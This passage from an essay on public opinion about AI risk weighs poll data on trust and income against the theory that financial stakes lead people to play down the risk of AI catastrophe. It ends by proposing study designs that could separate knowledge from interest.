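Trust varies with education too. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 32% of people without degrees and 19% of graduates thought they could hardly ever trust information from AI. Graduates were only slightly more likely to trust it most of the time (22% against 19%), and most of them chose "only some of the time". The pattern by income is similar, with 36% of people in households under $50,000 and 17% of those in households over $200,000 hardly ever trusting AI's information.

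Graduates' greater willingness to dismiss the risk of extinction probably doesn't come from trust in the AI industry. AIPI asked voters whether companies or the government should lead on safety standards for advanced AI. The government was chosen by 68% of degree holders and 58% of other voters, and companies by 21% of degree holders and 26% of other voters. The difference in support for companies is within sampling error, but there is no sign that graduates have more faith in companies to police themselves.

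It also does not seem to come from trust in government. CBS News reports that most respondents at every level of education doubted that US policy would ensure appropriate use of AI.

Trust in scientists could have the opposite effect from trust in companies, because people who trust scientists should take their warnings more seriously. Pollsters seem to have asked much less about trust in scientists in connection with AI. The results would also be hard to interpret, because AI researchers disagree so widely about the risk of catastrophe that someone who trusts them could hold almost any estimate.

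### The argument from interest

People often find it easy to believe things that benefit them financially. High earners are more likely to own shares that rise with the AI boom, or to have jobs in which AI makes them more productive. Employees of AI companies may have most of their wealth in their employer's stock. If these interests lead them to play down the dangers, lower concern among the rich or the technically skilled might have nothing to do with knowledge. People with insecure jobs, by contrast, may first fear losing their work to AI and then come to see it as a threat in every respect.

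High earners view AI more favorably than voters overall. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 54% of voters in households with at least $100,000 in income had a favorable view of AI, compared with 43% of all voters (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). But 53% of Republicans also had a favorable view, and their shareholdings are probably not the main reason.

The evidence on risk is much less favorable to the argument. Concern about extinction hardly differs by income. In the regressions in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, people with higher incomes were *more* concerned about AI in general, after adjusting for the other characteristics in the model. People who had worked in technology were about as concerned as everyone else in YouGov's poll. And in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers in industry gave the same median chance of extinction as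 those in universities. If a company salary made researchers complacent, the industry figure should have been lower. (Some university researchers also take money from AI companies or hope to work for them, which would make this comparison less clean.)

There is also little sign that people who expect AI to destroy jobs are generalizing from fear for their own. In March 2026, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. White-collar and blue-collar workers were almost equally likely to expect fewer jobs (71% and 73%).

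In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of February and March 2026, age groups that worried more about losing a job or hours to AI weren't more pessimistic about AI in general. Among those who were working, about a third of adults under 30 were worried, compared with almost half of those aged 30 to 49. Yet the younger group was at least as likely to expect AI to harm the country (53% against 47%). This suggests that people can be pessimistic about AI without worrying about their own jobs, but group averages can hide a link between individuals, so people who do worry about their jobs may still be more pessimistic.

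Worry about one's own job is also a poor measure of economic interest. In the same survey, about 48% of working Democrats and 31% of working Republicans were worried. Democrats' jobs are unlikely to be that much more exposed to AI. Some Democrats may say they are worried about their jobs because they dislike AI for other reasons. A correlation between job worry and fear of extinction could then come from a general attitude to AI rather than from anyone's finances.

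### Warnings from people with a stake

Some of the people with the most to gain from AI are warning about it, which is the most visible problem for the argument from interest. Landymore reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed Dario Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown. The researcher who had just left Anthropic said that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all".

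Skeptics reply that such warnings serve the companies. A company that tells the public its product might end the world is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Executives might also welcome strict rules that large companies can afford to follow but small rivals can't. About a quarter of Americans in Politico's poll saw the warnings as marketing.

The charge that executives stress the danger as a form of advertising isn't absurd, but it makes it harder to explain expert opinion by interest. If executives who dismiss the danger are protecting their profits and those who stress it are advertising, then interest can explain anything they say and predicts nothing. To be testable, the theory has to specify in advance who benefits from which message. The marketing theory, for example, might predict that executives warn more in public than in private, and that they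 stop once the warnings lead to rules that cost them money.

It also applies to some people much better than to others. A chief executive may gain from a reputation for building something dangerously powerful. An employee who resigns over the danger gives up a salary and perhaps stock, though a critic could point out that resigning brings attention. Academics with no connection to a company have less to gain from either message, though they may still want grants or publicity. Safety specialists depend on funders who take the risk seriously, so interest can bias people toward worry as well as away from it.

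Economic interest is less able to explain voters' opinions, because few voters have a financial stake in AI large enough to affect their views. Independents had the least favorable view of AI in Balara's report, with 64% viewing it unfavorably, compared with 61% of Democrats. Independents have no party line to defend and no obvious financial reason to dislike AI more than others do.

### Data that could separate interest from knowledge

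Economic interest in AI and knowledge of it are hard to separate because they usually occur together. An AI engineer has both and a retired cleaner probably has neither, so comparing these two people can't show whether interest or knowledge explains a difference in their views of AI risk. It is more useful to study people who have one without the other, such as a recruiter who owns stock in an AI company but knows little about the technology, or a retired machine learning professor who owns no AI stock.

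With enough of them, researchers could fit an equation such as

risk judgment = *a* + *b* × knowledge + *c* × stake + *d* × party + error

A study would have to measure knowledge with a test, since self-ratings barely correlate with test scores. It should measure economic stake using facts such as a person's employer, shareholdings and occupation, not by asking whether they feel threatened. If economic interest makes people discount catastrophe, *c* should be negative among people with equal knowledge. The outcome should be a question about catastrophe, because a negative *c* for general concern might only mean that people who profit from AI are pleased about it.

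Even that wouldn't settle the direction of causation, because people who think AI is safe are more willing to invest in it. An experiment could settle it. Researchers could give randomly chosen participants a few hundred dollars' worth of shares in a fund of AI companies, give the rest shares of equal value in an unrelated fund, and ask everyone about AI risk some months later. A clear effect from such a small stake would be strong evidence for the argument from interest. Finding no effect would be little evidence about AI executives, because a career is a much stronger incentive than a few hundred dollars.

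The best evidence about employees of AI companies would come from surveying the same people repeatedly, including after they leave. If worry made them leave, their estimates of the risk should rise before they resign. If their pay had been lowering their estimates, the rise should come later, once they have sold their stock.
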